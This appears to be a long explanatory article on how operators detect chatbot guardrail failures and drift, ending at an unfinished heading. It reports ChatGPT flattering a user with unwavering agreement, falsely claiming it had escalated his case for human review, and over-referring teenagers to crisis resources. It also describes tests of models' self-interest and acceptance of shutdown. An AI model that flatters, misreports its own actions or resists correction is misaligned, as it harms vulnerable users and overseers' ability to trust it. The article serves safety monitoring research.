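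Adler ran some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab developed together and made public in March 2025. These classifiers label messages for signs related to emotional well-being, such as whether a chatbot validates a user's feelings. In one sample of 200 messages described in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

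A single agreeable reply is harmless, so a check that looks at each message separately has little reason to act on either label. The pattern appears only when someone counts the labels across many replies. An operator could set an alert for when, say, 80% of the last 200 replies agree with the user without reservation. That threshold would have flagged the Brooks sample.

The published results don't show whether that would be a good alarm, because they don't include a comparison with ordinary conversations. The alarm would be useless if a three-hour conversation about planning a wedding also had unwavering agreement in 80% of replies, but it could be very useful if the usual share were 20%. Adler also ran the classifiers on a conversation he already knew had gone badly. OpenAI had called the classifiers a first step and hadn't committed to using them, so his results don't show that the company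 received these warnings and ignored them.

ChatGPT also misled Brooks about its ability to report their conversation, a failure that can be detected in the transcripts without a classifier. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later that it had marked the case for human review. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT can't do either and can't see whether any automatic flags exist. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back with more detail, but over several emails he saw no sign that anyone had read his report or passed it on.

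One case can establish that such a failure is possible and show engineers which signals were present beforehand, but it can't show how common the failure is. Brooks's transcripts became available because of what happened to him, and researchers rarely see conversations of the same length that ended harmlessly. A larger study led by Jared Moore of Stanford University has the same limitation, because its 391,562 messages come from 19 users who had all reported psychological harm, according to Futurism.

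### The same remarks, together or spread out

Peart and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether models notice distress that emerges gradually. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London and wrote a conversation of everyday requests, such as help with a message to a friend. They added five cues to it that pointed to depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each cue had a low-, medium- and high-strength version. At low strength, a depressed user writes that he is "not sleeping well", and at high strength that he can't sleep at all and feels "completely wired".

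Combining three conditions with three strengths produced nine scenarios, each run in two forms. In the concentrated form, all five cues came in the user's 21st message. In the dispersed form, one cue came in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The other messages stayed the same.

An AI judge classified the model's reply to message 21 on a five-level scale: ignoring the distress, showing empathy only, gently suggesting support, firmly telling the user to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had decided which level they expected in each case. Where they differed, the study used the lower one.

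| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least suggested support, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

All six models responded more weakly when the cues were spread out, just as models do worse at ordinary tasks when instructions arrive in pieces. The support workers hardly changed their expectations. Only one lowered the standard, and only for high-strength depression.

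GPT-5.5's rate fell from 59% to 3%, but it usually didn't ignore the user. It at least suggested support in 71% of the dispersed conversations (last column), though the support workers wanted more than that in eight of the nine scenarios. An operator whose policy required only a gentle suggestion would count the same replies as a 71% success rate.

The design doesn't show why the models did worse with the dispersed form. The concentrated form puts all five cues in the message the model is answering, while the dispersed form puts four of them in earlier messages. The models may have trouble combining scattered signs, or they may simply respond most to the latest message. A version with all five cues in message 1, followed by everyday requests, would help separate these explanations. The score also covers only the reply to message 21, so a model that recommended a doctor at message 16 and didn't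 repeat itself would get no credit.

The user messages were scripted, so if a model asked how the user was feeling, the next message didn't answer and continued with the everyday task. Peart and colleagues also ran the models through the API with no system prompt and with reasoning switched off, so they tested the models without the classifiers, memory or safety summaries of the finished products. The judge was a Claude model, which might favour other Claude models, though one of the researchers scored 80 replies herself and her scores closely matched the judge's (weighted kappa 0.93).

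A second study, *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), simulates users who become more heated as the conversation goes on. A language model plays the users, with personalities drawn from 298 ethically difficult dialogues. Each user goes through five stages: introducing a morally awkward situation with some detachment, starting to judge others and avoid responsibility, getting angry, challenging the assistant directly, and restating their position with weary finality.

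The chatbots mostly stayed polite and safe, but they had trouble combining empathy with ethical guidance. Deng and colleagues sort the failures into three categories with seven subtypes. A chatbot might misjudge the user's feelings, give poor ethical guidance, or let either empathy or guidance crowd out the other. For example, if a man explains why he has stopped visiting his sick father, a chatbot might comfort him so warmly that it endorses the decision, or lecture him until he stops listening.

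These breakdowns became more likely as the simulated user got angrier. Since the user's anger always increases with the length of the conversation, the result can't separate the effects of anger and length. Deng and colleagues designed the simulated users to be adversarial, and say they aren't meant to reproduce real users faithfully. Neither study can therefore estimate how often guardrails fail in live conversations.

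### Testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested a finished product, ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. It alerts parents who have linked their account to their child's when the child's conversations suggest a serious risk such as suicide. The group's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. The testers posed as teenagers, so these users were simulated too.

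To test the alerts, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert.

In the wider tests, which ran for weeks, parents' accounts received four alerts. An account from before the launch had 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant crisis resources. It produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. An account from after the launch had 251 such prompts and also produced two alerts, both within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a statement is.

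OpenAI disputes the results. In a statement in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), it argues that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) includes a fuller version of the statement, which adds that in that case the tests "would not establish whether parental safety notifications work as designed". OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and updated a help page to say so. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and they stand by their interpretation.

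The dispute depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, and the published report doesn't give that number. If all 12 accounts had been, zero alerts would put the true alert rate for such conversations below about 22%, with 95% confidence. If only six had been, the limit would be about 39%. Even an alert rate at either limit would be poor for explicit statements about suicide. If only one or two had been, the test provides almost no evidence about how well the alerts work.

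The delay also weakens the theory about account history. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of earlier conversations, but they had also been linked for much longer. A tester could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, waiting a day and then starting the first conversation.

Outsiders also can't observe the human review that comes before a parental alert. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes OpenAI's Lauren Jonas, who said at the launch that employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, with a target of one hour. It also reports OpenAI's suggestion that a technical problem may have delayed messages. A missing alert could therefore mean that the classifier failed to flag the conversation, that a reviewer dismissed the flag or that the message was delayed. OpenAI could use its logs to determine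 which happened, but a parent can't tell these cases apart.

ChatGPT's replies to 201 test prompts that warranted a crisis resource also changed. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share that named any resource fell only from 77% to 74%, and the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two periods, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. It also didn't measure how well its raters agreed.

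Whether a user gets a reminder to take a break can depend heavily on how the monitor defines the end of a conversation. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, the testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. A monitor that resets with every new chat can miss a teenager who has been using the app all evening.

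Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It also sponsored Adam's Law, a California law that takes effect in July 2027, and says ChatGPT failed to meet the law's requirements in three areas. OpenAI endorsed the law.

### Fiction, grief and ordinary distress

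A monitor designed to detect gradual danger will also raise false alarms. A novelist may spend 200 messages on a character who wants to die. A running risk score would rise with almost every message, and an inaccurate summary might include "user has described a plan to end his life". Re-reading the conversation works better here, because the first message explains that the user is writing a novel. But people in real distress also write stories, so a monitor can't treat the word "novel" as proof that the user is safe.

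Grief is harder because the feelings are the user's own. A widow who writes that she can't sleep, has stopped cooking and sees no point in the weekend shows three of the student's five signs. The rest of what she writes may suggest that she is in danger or that she is mourning normally. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so an operator shouldn't expect one obviously correct reply to her.

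Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT was too cautious with prompts about ADHD. It offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 such prompts, though the organization's experts had judged that none called for one. The report notes that teenagers who constantly see such referrals may have stopped reading them by the time they need one.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Suppose a monitor covers 100,000 teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and 150 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. That rate, 0.15%, is OpenAI's estimate for all users and may not fit teenagers. If the monitor catches 90% of these teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces 135 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. If each flag only makes ChatGPT ask how the user is doing, about 1,000 teenagers get an unnecessary question. If each flag alerts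 a parent, about 1,000 families get a frightening message by mistake, and some teenagers may lose privacy at home because the monitor flagged a short story they wrote.

Human review can remove most of these errors. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the wrong flags and confirm 95% of the right ones, parents receive about 128 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones. But company employees then read the private messages of more than 1,100 teenagers a week, and urgent alerts wait in the same queue as the others. OpenAI also uses human review before it takes action against users. *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company can dismiss flagged cases as low risk and that people can appeal a ban.

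Developers have published much less about these false alarms than about missed crises. OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. Novelists and widows are too rare in everyday chats to affect that average, so the result is good evidence only for ordinary requests such as recipes and homework. Peart and colleagues didn't test mild remarks, and they warn that a model trained to notice scattered distress might treat a single late night as a warning sign. They recommend adding conversations in which the remarks are mild and don't suggest a crisis even when taken together. An operator could write one such conversation for each harmful one in its tests, for example one in which the student mentions a bad night, a skipped breakfast and a dull lecture, and count how often the monitor flags them.

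## Telling a real change from ordinary variation

A guardrail's flag rate, an AI judge's coherence score and the share of thumbs-down ratings all vary from day to day, even when nothing is wrong with the service. This variation can have at least six sources.

| Source | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 flags yesterday, 60 today | Calculate how much the count would vary by luck |
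| Random model output | The model refuses a request on Monday and answers the same one on Tuesday | Send the same requests to an unchanged system twice |
| Traffic mix | Exams begin, and biology questions double | Compare rates within each subject |
| Product change | A new button in the app sends the same borderline question thousands of times | Compare users who have the button with users who don't |
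| Changed judge | A supplier updates the model behind the AI judge | Have both judges label the same replies |
| Changed system | A new classifier flags more | Send a fixed set of prompts to both versions |

Only the last row describes a change in the guardrail or the model. Several of these can also happen in the same week.

### How far a count moves by chance

A guardrail that flags 0.05% of 100,000 daily requests raises 50 flags on an average day. If the flags are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is about the square root of the average, or 7, so a day with 60 flags is 1.4 standard deviations above the average. Even if nothing had changed, the guardrail would raise 60 or more flags on about one day in eleven, so one such day is weak evidence of a change.

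A service with a million requests a day would average 500 flags, with a standard deviation of 22. A count of 600 flags in a day would again be a 20% rise, but it is 4.5 standard deviations above the average and would almost never happen by chance.

These calculations assume that the operator knows the long-run average. If it has only yesterday's count for comparison, the uncertainty is larger because both counts vary by chance. The difference between 50 and 60 is then about one standard deviation, and the difference between 500 and 600 is about three.

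Flags are often not independent. As with Fable 5, one sentence that stays in a conversation can trigger a classifier repeatedly. If every affected conversation produces four flags, 500 flags come from 125 conversations, and the standard deviation doubles to 45. A day with 600 flags is then only 2.2 standard deviations above average. An operator can avoid counting repeated flags by counting affected conversations or users instead. It can also measure the standard deviation of the count over a quiet period and use that if it is larger than the square root of the average count.

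### The same request, refused once and answered once

*The Instability of Safety* showed that a model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the study's 876 harmful prompts received more than one label across all 20 combinations of temperature and random seed.

Those percentages depend on how finely the study divided the replies. With three labels (refusal, partial answer and full answer), the average over the four models was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as full ones and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

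Labels also varied far more on some subjects than on others. Fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a label for 89% of requests about copyrighted text, but this happened with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. The study suggests that labels vary most where it is unclear what counts as harmful, so an operator should expect more random variation in areas where its own policy is vague.

Some of the flips came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 wrote identical replies in all five runs for 154 prompts, yet the judge labeled the replies to nine of those prompts inconsistently.

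Three runs per prompt are usually enough to find a model's most common decision, but not to rule out occasional failures. If a model answers a harmful request one time in 20, all three runs will be refusals 86% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that three or fewer samples can't establish how reliable a model is. It found occasional failures in every model it tested, even with conservative settings.

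The total number of refusals over many prompts varies much less between runs than the individual decisions do. Suppose a model always refuses 900 of an operator's 1,000 test prompts and refuses each of the other 100 half the time. Two runs of the unchanged model will disagree on about 50 prompts. But most of these disagreements cancel out in the total, because some prompts switch from refused to answered and others switch the other way. Both totals will be near 950 and will typically differ by about 7, or 0.7 percentage points. An engineer who sees one prompt switch from refused to answered after an update has learned almost nothing about the update.

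### Comparing an unchanged system with itself

The difference between two measurements of an unchanged system is called the noise floor. An operator can measure it directly:

1. It fixes a set of prompts, the model version, all settings and the judge.
2. It runs the whole set twice, preferably on different days and servers, and records the difference between the two scores.
3. It repeats this until it has, say, 40 such differences.
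4. It takes the value that only two of the 40 exceed as its noise floor.
5. When a new version arrives, it runs the same prompts on the old and new versions and investigates if the difference is above the floor.

Chance produces larger differences when an operator compares several versions and looks at the gap between the best and the worst. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, simulated this with four identical models, each tested on 100 harmful requests. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates was typically 8 percentage points, and gaps from 2 to 16 points were unremarkable. A team that tests four candidate classifiers on 100 prompts and picks the winner by 8 points may have picked one that is no better than the others. Zhang and colleagues added the simulation after noticing that they had drawn an unsupported conclusion from such gaps.

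Testing both versions on the same prompts makes small differences easier to detect, because hard prompts are then hard for both. In one of the team's comparisons, two models gave different verdicts on only seven of 100 prompts, but all seven differed in the same direction. If chance alone decided the direction, all seven would match about one time in 64.

### Fixed prompts and changed outcomes

A fixed prompt set removes the effect of changing traffic, since the "users" send the same messages every time. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging whole deployed systems, propose a simple statistic for such a set:

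D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes.

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose two versions of a system receive the same 1,000 requests, and the new version refuses 40 that the old one answered and answers 40 that the old one refused. The refusal rate is the same, but D, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is 8%. Reviewers can read those 80 requests and decide whether the new outcomes are better.

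Abbas and colleagues point out that a high D isn't necessarily bad, since an update may fix mistakes. D also can't detect a change in what an answer contains. If the airline's assistant starts giving the wrong dose of paracetamol, its outcome is still "answer".

The paper's formula doesn't subtract the noise floor. In the earlier example with 100 wavering prompts, an unchanged model would have a D of about 5%, so an 8% result would leave about 3 percentage points to explain. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure natural or simulated drift.

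An operator can use stored replies to check whether a new judge caused a change in a measured rate. *The Instability of Safety* had two judges label the same 35,005 replies. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 87.0% of them as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 80.4%. An operator that switched from the first judge to the second would see its refusal rate fall by 6.6 points on the same replies. It should therefore have both judges label the same replies, and calibrate the new judge on human labels, before combining their results in one chart.

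Fixed prompts become less useful over time because developers may adjust the guardrail until it passes them, and because users start making new kinds of requests that the prompts don't cover. An operator can add new prompts every few months, but it should keep reporting results on the old ones separately for a while. Otherwise, a difference caused by the new prompts will look like a change in the system.

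### When the mix of traffic changes

Suppose a guardrail refuses 2% of biology requests and 0.01% of all others. If biology makes up 5% of traffic, the overall refusal rate is

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.01% = 0.1095%.

Now exams begin, and biology's share rises to 10%:

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.01% = 0.209%.

A guardrail's refusal rate can rise because users are asking different things, even if nobody has changed the guardrail. If refusals rise from 1,095 to 2,090 per million requests for this reason, a test of statistical significance would correctly detect a change, since the increase is far more than chance could explain.

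To separate the two, an operator can reweight the new week to the old week's mix:

1. It sorts both weeks' requests by subject, using the same labelling program for both.
2. It calculates the refusal rate within each subject.
3. It multiplies the new week's rates by the old week's shares and adds up the results.

In the example, this gives 0.1095% again, so the guardrail hasn't changed. Suppose instead that the refusal rate for biology also rose, from 2% to 2.5%. The overall rate would be 0.259%, more than double the old one. Reweighted to the old mix, it would be 0.1345%, so the guardrail accounts for a rise of only 23%.

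A steady overall refusal rate can also hide a change. If biology's share halves to 2.5% while its refusal rate doubles to 4%, the overall rate stays at about 0.11%.

Reweighting corrects only for the categories the operator chose. If "biology" includes both school homework and virology, a shift from homework to virology would look like a stricter guardrail. The guardrail can also change the traffic, since refused users may rephrase their questions and send them again, which raises biology's share. In subjects with very little traffic, a single refusal can double the refusal rate, so an operator can merge such subjects or wait for more data.

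The same method works for languages, apps and software versions, and it can also reveal the effect of a product change. Suppose the airline adds a button labelled "Travelling with medicines?" that sends a standard question, and the classifier wrongly flags that question. Fixed prompts would show no change in the classifier. But if the airline gives the button to half its users first, it can compare the two halves in the same week, with the season, news and model version the same for both.

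### Two hundred charts

Suppose an operator has 20 assistants and tracks ten measures for each, so it has 200 charts to check every day. If each chart raises a false alarm on 1% of days, the operator will get two false alarms a day on average, and at least one on 87% of days. Staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

Factories have long used control charts to decide which changes in a measure to investigate. To set one up, the operator picks a quiet period of perhaps eight weeks and calculates the measure's average and standard deviation. The operator then draws limits three standard deviations above and below the average and investigates only the days outside them. For a guardrail that averages 50 flags a day with a standard deviation of about 7, the limits are 29 and 71. The lower limit matters too, because a sudden drop can mean the guardrail has stopped working.

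With these limits, an unchanged measure falls outside them on about 0.27% of days, so 200 charts still produce a false alarm about every two days. The operator could instead keep the 1% limits but act only when the same chart raises an alarm two days in a row. If the days are independent, that cuts false alarms across all 200 charts to about one every 50 days, but it delays every real alarm by at least a day. The operator may prefer to accept more false alarms for a guardrail against advice on suicide, but could wait for the weekly figures on the tone of replies about baggage.

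The average should account for regular patterns before the operator sets limits. If business users are away at weekends, a single average for the whole week will be too high for Sundays. The operator can compare each Sunday with earlier Sundays instead.

#### Small changes that last

A control chart catches sudden jumps but is slow to catch small, lasting changes. If the average rises permanently from 50 flags a day to 60, only about one day in 13 will exceed the limit of 71, so the operator will wait almost two weeks on average for an alarm.

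A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

new total = old total + today's flags − 55, or zero if that is negative.

The 55 is halfway between the normal 50 flags a day and the 60 that the operator wants to detect. On normal days the total tends to fall back to zero, but if the average rises to 60, the total tends to grow by 5 a day. Suppose the operator sets the alarm at 24 and the next five days bring 61, 58, 66, 54 and 63 flags. The total goes to 6, 9, 20, 19 and 27, so the alarm goes off on the fifth day, even though none of the five days crossed the ordinary limit of 71.

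### Checking every day without fooling oneself

Teams often compare a new classifier with the old one every morning and stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant, which makes false alarms much more likely. If the two classifiers are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. Ten tests, equally spaced as the data accumulate, raise the chance of at least one significant result to about 19%.

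Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One kind asks how much more likely the data would be if the rate had risen than if it had stayed the same. Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise from 50 to 60 flags a day. For a day with x flags, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

ratio = 1.2^x × e^(−10).

A day with 60 flags has a ratio of about 2.6, which is mild evidence of a rise, while a day with 50 has a ratio of 0.41, which is evidence against one. The operator multiplies the daily ratios together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. If the rate hasn't risen, the chance that the product will ever reach 100 is at most 1%, however often the operator checks.

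Five days with 60 flags each bring the product of the daily ratios to about 110, which sets off the alarm. In the service with a million requests a day, a single day with 600 flags has a ratio of about 12,000, which is enough to set off the alarm that day.

This test suits a comparison with a clear starting date, such as the release of a new classifier, better than monitoring that runs for years. After a month of normal days, the product is so close to zero that a real rise would take weeks to bring it back up. CUSUM avoids this by resetting its total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, which amounts to starting the test again. These resets remove the lifetime limit on false alarms, so a CUSUM chart will eventually raise one.

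### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

In 2023, people disagreed about whether ChatGPT had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of its models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June of that year and reported large changes on several tasks (summarised in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). But a model that scores worse on a test may have lost an ability, or it may still have the ability and behave differently.

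Suppose a test of whether a model can recognise primes uses 500 numbers, all of them prime. If one version of the model always answers "yes" and the next always answers "no", the score falls from 100% to 0%. Neither version can recognise a prime, so the fall doesn't reflect a loss of mathematical ability, even though it looks like one. If the test also included 500 numbers that aren't prime, both versions would score 50%.

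Suppose a test runs a model's code exactly as written, and a new version of the model puts formatting marks around its code so that it displays neatly in a chat window. Every program now fails, although the code is as good as before. Removing the marks before running the test would show this.

Users can have good reason to complain when a model's behaviour changes, even if its abilities haven't. If a model starts adding formatting marks to its code, for example, a company whose software runs that code directly would find that its product had stopped working. The distinction matters because the company can fix this by stripping out the marks or adjusting its instructions, but neither will bring back a lost ability.

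The same applies to guardrails. If an assistant stops answering questions about doses, its model may know less about medicine or may have become more cautious. An operator can ask the same questions in a setting where the policy clearly allows an answer, such as a test account for pharmacists. Correct answers there would show that the model still has the knowledge.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions twice and found that its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kaplan calls this the closest published counterpart to his own measurement of the noise floor. He also describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both studies concern natural changes in live products. According to Kaplan,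 neither group reported how small a change it could have detected.

### An instrument with a known precision

Kaplan wanted a test for drift that comes with a stated precision, like a laboratory scale. His October 2026 paper measures what he calls disposition, a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. He tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of questions:

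- 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needs, each in six wordings;
- 30 questions about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, also in six wordings;
- 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

Another model scored the replies. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 of them again.

Kaplan measured ordinary variation by having each version of a model answer every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 40 such comparisons, his 95% confidence intervals wrongly indicated a difference twice, as many times as expected. Most of the variation came from the models' randomness, and only 2% to 16% came from the scoring model. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scoring model.

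Even this noise floor was too low for some comparisons. When Kaplan ran the unmodified model on different servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. An operator that measures the floor on one server and then tests an update on another could mistake the difference between servers for drift.

#### Making drift of a known strength

Kaplan then created drift on purpose. He trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing a different share of the correct answers, from none to all, with subtly harmful ones for each copy. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the share of bad advice differed. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions fell, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

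| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can switch this off to save time and money. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice looked normal, and Kaplan could rule out a drift of more than about 3 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the same copy was 30 points worse. An operator that tests only with reasoning on could therefore see a sharp decline after a seemingly harmless change of settings.

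The smallest drift the test can detect depends on the questions. Kaplan defines it as the drift the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the self-interest questions, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. For the harmful requests, which matter most for guardrails, it was 11 to 23 points. The test would therefore miss a 10-point fall in refusals more than a quarter of the time at best and more than three quarters of the time at worst. Halving the smallest detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

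Very rare failures require even more data. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Replies to six wordings of one question don't count as six independent replies.

Training on correct medical advice also lowered the share of harmful requests that the models refused, by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the unmodified models. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory. Still, an operator that trains a model on harmless company documents should compare it with the original, because a comparison with another trained copy would not show such a drop.

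All the drift in this experiment was simulated. The results show that the instrument can detect a large, deliberate change, but the experiment did not measure how often or how much commercial models drift.

### Detectors for live traffic

Kaplan's method needs a fixed set of questions. Other detectors monitor the traffic itself, so they can respond to things nobody thought to ask about, but they are also affected by every change in what users write.

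#### DriftGuard

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, studied classifiers that detect toxic comments online. They argue that a single measure of how much the text has changed can miss the changes that matter, so their system tracks several. One compares short sequences of letters in old and new comments. Others track attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, the amount of toxicity it predicts, and the share of all comments that are toxic but go undetected. An alarm from any of these measures triggers an update of the classifier.

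One test compared comments from 2017 in the Civil Comments collection with earlier ones. The general measure of the text was 0.08, well below its alarm threshold of 0.30. But identity attacks had risen by 3.25 percentage points and missed toxic comments by 1.23 points, and both monitors raised an alarm because their thresholds were 0.5 points. This drift was natural, though the researchers balanced the samples by year and label and ran the test on stored data. In another test, they applied a classifier trained on one dataset to a different one made to be difficult. This simulated change was far more abrupt than most services experience. The general measure reached 0.28 and again raised no alarm.

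The general monitor would have caught the switch of datasets if the team had set its threshold at 0.25. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as choices about risk and didn't derive them by comparing unchanged batches. As a result, the 0.5-point threshold for missed comments looks low. If the earlier batch had as many comments as the 2017 sample (6,500) and the true rate was 6.5% in both, chance alone would push the difference above 0.5 points about one time in eight. The observed difference of 1.23 points is more convincing, but an operator that copied the 0.5-point threshold would get many false alarms.

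The monitor for missed comments also needs labels showing which comments are actually toxic. The experiments had these labels from the start, but in live use an operator would have to wait for human reviews or rely on weaker signs of toxicity.

#### Nautilus Compass and messages that no user wrote

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector for coding assistants that gradually stop following their instructions in long sessions. It compares each incoming prompt with 60 example sentences, 25 about good working habits and 35 about known mistakes. If the prompt is closer to the sentences about mistakes, the detector adds a warning to the assistant's instructions.

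In Wang's own sessions, an estimated 80% of false alerts came from automatic notices that the detector treated as user prompts. The software around a coding assistant sends it these notices, for example when a task finishes. They contained technical words such as "timeout" that also appeared in the example sentences about mistakes. Wang added a filter that recognises and skips them.

The same error can create a false trend. Suppose a detector raises 100 false alerts a day, 80 of them from automatic notices. If a software update doubles the number of notices, the detector will raise 180 false alerts a day, although neither the users nor the assistant has changed. Operators should record who or what wrote each message and chart the alerts from each source separately.

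The 80% figure is one developer's estimate from real sessions, and Wang gives no counts. The evidence that the detector works is weaker still. On 100 invented prompts, it ranked a bad prompt above a good one 92% of the time, but only after Wang had turned some of the prompts it got wrong into new example sentences. The paper's summary reports 83% for prompts from real sessions, but according to its evaluation section, those results are yet to come. The detector scores the assistant's input, not its replies, so it can't directly show that the assistant has drifted.

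#### Regime-Conditional Verification

If users start sending a new kind of harmful request that the classifier doesn't recognise, the requests pass and the flag rate stays the same. Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor to detect this problem. It uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong. It makes separate estimates for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because the errors differ: a wrong "safe" verdict misses a harmful request, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks a harmless one. A sequential test for each group raises an alarm if too many verdicts seem likely to be wrong. The monitor needs no human labels while it runs, but the operator must have access to the classifier's internals.

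Sandoval and Topcu simulated the drift by taking recorded traffic and gradually mixing in requests from a category of harm that the monitor hadn't been trained on. The category's share rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They did this for ten categories, ten times each, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. In the median run, the alarm came when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic and about 420 of its items had arrived.

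The monitor also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs with nothing mixed in, or 16%. A simpler method, which checks whether the spread of the classifier's scores has changed, also detected all 100 cases and raised no false alarms in the clean runs. It was only slightly slower, detecting the change after 13.4% of traffic, or about 570 items. If an operator only wants an alarm, the simpler method looks better on these figures. The main advantage of the more complex method is that it can also correct doubtful verdicts.

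The last experiment examined what happens after an alarm. Once Sandoval and Topcu had repaired the monitor for a new category, they added that category to its baseline of normal traffic and introduced another. In five such series, the monitor missed a new category twice, once when it was the fourth introduced and once when it was the fifth. By then, the "normal" traffic contained so much harmful material that the new category no longer changed the counts. An operator that resets its baseline after every alarm can have the same problem, so it should also keep the original baseline and periodically compare traffic against it.

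## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

Drift detectors raise an alarm only after a change has reached users. A developer can also estimate a new model's failure rates before release by having it answer real messages that users sent to the model it will replace. OpenAI published a method for this, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. It tests a model on stored conversations, whereas shadow deployment tests a guardrail on live traffic.

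Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps. If GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2, they are:

1. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after software has removed identifying information. It keeps everything that came before each message and deletes GPT-5.2's reply and all later turns.
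2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has tracked before.
4. An AI judge labels each reply for every known fault. If it finds 25 hateful replies in 100,000, the forecast for hate is 25 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the same judge labels GPT-5.4's live replies with the same instructions, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

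### The study of four models

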